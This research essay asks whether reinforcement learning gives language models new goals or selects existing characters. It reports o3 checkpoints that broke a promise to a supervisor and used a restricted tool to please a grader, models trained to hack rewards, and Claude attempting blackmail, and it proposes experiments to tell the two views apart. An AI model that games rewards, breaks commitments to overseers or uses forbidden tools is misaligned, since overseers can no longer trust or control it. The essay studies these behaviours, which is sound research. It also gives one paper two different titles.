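If a model aims to please its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this prediction to study checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

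Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain why one set of documents would not be enough. If a model starts writing a certain kind of loop after reading that graders reward it, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like such loops, or simply have become more familiar with them. The contrast reduces these problems:

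grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it and the other authority does not − rate when their preferences are reversed

In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. On coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during RL.

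This is some of the best evidence that RL can strengthen something like a goal, because the behaviour changed with beliefs about how to earn approval. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small during the same run, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoint had just absorbed the documents better. The method also detected known dispositions. The average gap was 86 points for a gpt-oss-120b model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, and 33 for the unmodified model.

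It is still unclear whether RL installed the disposition. The earlier o3 checkpoint had already been through some RL, so its 16-point gap can't serve as a baseline for the model before RL. The model may also have already learned a tendency to please assessors from text, and RL may have helped it act on that tendency by teaching it more about how graders work. Running the same test on the model before any RL would help separate these explanations.

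### Rewarding an arbitrary aim

Pleasing a grader resembles what many people in the training text do, such as students who study only for marks. A stronger test of whether RL installs a goal would reward an aim that no familiar character has.

The constitution experiment included a fairly arbitrary preference for six listed cheeses over six others. The original model rarely chose the listed cheeses, and after training it almost always did. But the training combined documents, written examples and RL, so the result does not show what RL could have done alone. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to control how often a model produces a behavior before RL. The experimenters fine-tune a model to produce a chosen quotation 20% of the time and random film quotations otherwise, then reward it for the chosen quotation. Someone could do the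 same with a goal, using examples of it from several settings instead of a fixed sentence.

An arbitrary aim may be easier for RL to teach than a difficult task. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two travel plans, and the reward favours the one that crosses more bridges. A model that ignores bridges picks that plan half the time, so RL has successes to reinforce from the first step. Before training, the model would pick it 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, assuming independent choices. RL might make it do so almost every time by reinforcing individual choices that were already common.

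A consistent pattern could still be a habit of picking certain words. An experiment could distinguish the two as follows:

1. Check that the starting model's choices are unrelated to the number of bridges.
2. Reward the aim in a few settings. Train one control copy with random rewards and another by supervised training on the favoured choices.
3. Test all the copies on unfamiliar tasks that need different actions to reach more bridges, including some with instructions to avoid bridges.
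4. Use contrasting documents to change which route the model believes has more bridges, and check whether its choice changes too.

If the RL model took new actions to reach bridges and the control trained with random rewards did not, the reward would have installed an aim, in the sense that the model pursued bridges more often than it did before RL. Comparing the RL model with the supervised copy would show whether RL was necessary.

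### An old direction with a new use

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* compares activations within language models trained with an almost meaningless reward. The researchers trained the models in a maze they designed to have no emotional associations, then extracted one direction from the models' activations on rewarded paths and another from those on punished paths. They tested both directions on tasks unrelated to the maze.

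The punishment direction made words about failure and impossibility more likely and aligned with negative emotion concepts. Adding it to the activations made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more often and express more uncertainty. The reward direction had the reverse effects, and the two directions were nearly opposite. They had the same effects in models that had never trained on the maze. The researchers conclude that RL used an existing representation of how well things are going for the system's goals, but they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

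This is good evidence that the models already represented success and failure, but it does not show that they already aimed to reach the rewarded places, which had no special value before training. Training must at least have connected those places with the existing direction. A crosscoder could miss such a connection, just as it could miss new circuits built from old features. The effects also largely persisted when supervised training replaced RL, so this way of learning is not specific to RL.

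### Characters or new drives?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A simple mathematical version treats the starting model as a mixture of characters c:

p₀(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) · p₀(y | x, c), summed over the characters

Here x is the prompt and y the response. If RL only selects among characters, it changes P(c | x), the weight of each character, but not how each character responds. A small amount of training could then have broad effects, because raising the weight of a dishonest character would also make all its other traits more common.

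Several findings fit this view. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes an earlier Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks became more broadly misaligned. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on neural network internals, reports that representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude affect how often it hacks rewards or attempts blackmail. Selection could also explain why an instruction to cheat during RL reduces cheating later. An obedient character would cheat when told to, so the reward would not favor a dishonest one.

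The opposing view is that enough RL can build drives that no character in the text had. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that many different motives can produce the same rewarded actions, so the reward does little to determine which one a model learns. It also notes that RL alone can bring randomly initialised networks to superhuman performance. These networks have no characters to select, so RL must be able to create goal-directed behaviour without them. The character a model started with may matter less as developers spend more on RL. Anthropic lists as open questions whether later training adds goals beyond those of the simulated characters, and whether longer training will make models less like characters.

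Defenders of selection have to explain why the grader gap grew during RL that targeted only capabilities. They could say that RL selected a character who works for approval, but if they can invent a suitable character after every result, no result could count against their view. They also have to explain why RL taught gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests written in mathematical form but hardly changed its answers to plainly worded ones, since a change of character should have affected both.

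Whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat depended on fewer than 200 examples of cheating, and the direction found after maze training already had similar effects before that training. Those who think RL builds new drives would have to explain both results. Khursheed and colleagues found that severe misalignment on unrelated questions stayed near zero after both kinds of RL. This is awkward for both sides, because learning to break rules produced neither a thoroughly bad character nor a broad drive to do harm.

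The mixture formula suggests a test that nobody appears to have run on these models. An experimenter would write a short character description, fix it before seeing the test tasks, and give it to the starting model. If that model's choices then predicted the RL model's choices in many new settings, selection would be a good explanation. The description must be short because a long enough one could specify the RL model's choice in every setting.

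Controlled pretraining would be a more direct test. Researchers could remove stories and discussions about pleasing examiners or exploiting rewards, train one model on the remaining text and another on the full text, and give both the same RL. They would measure the grader gap before RL and at regular intervals during it. If the gap grew only in the model trained on the full text, that would support selection. If it grew equally in both, and researchers could find no sign in the filtered model before RL of a character that pleases examiners or exploits rewards, the case for a new drive would be much stronger.
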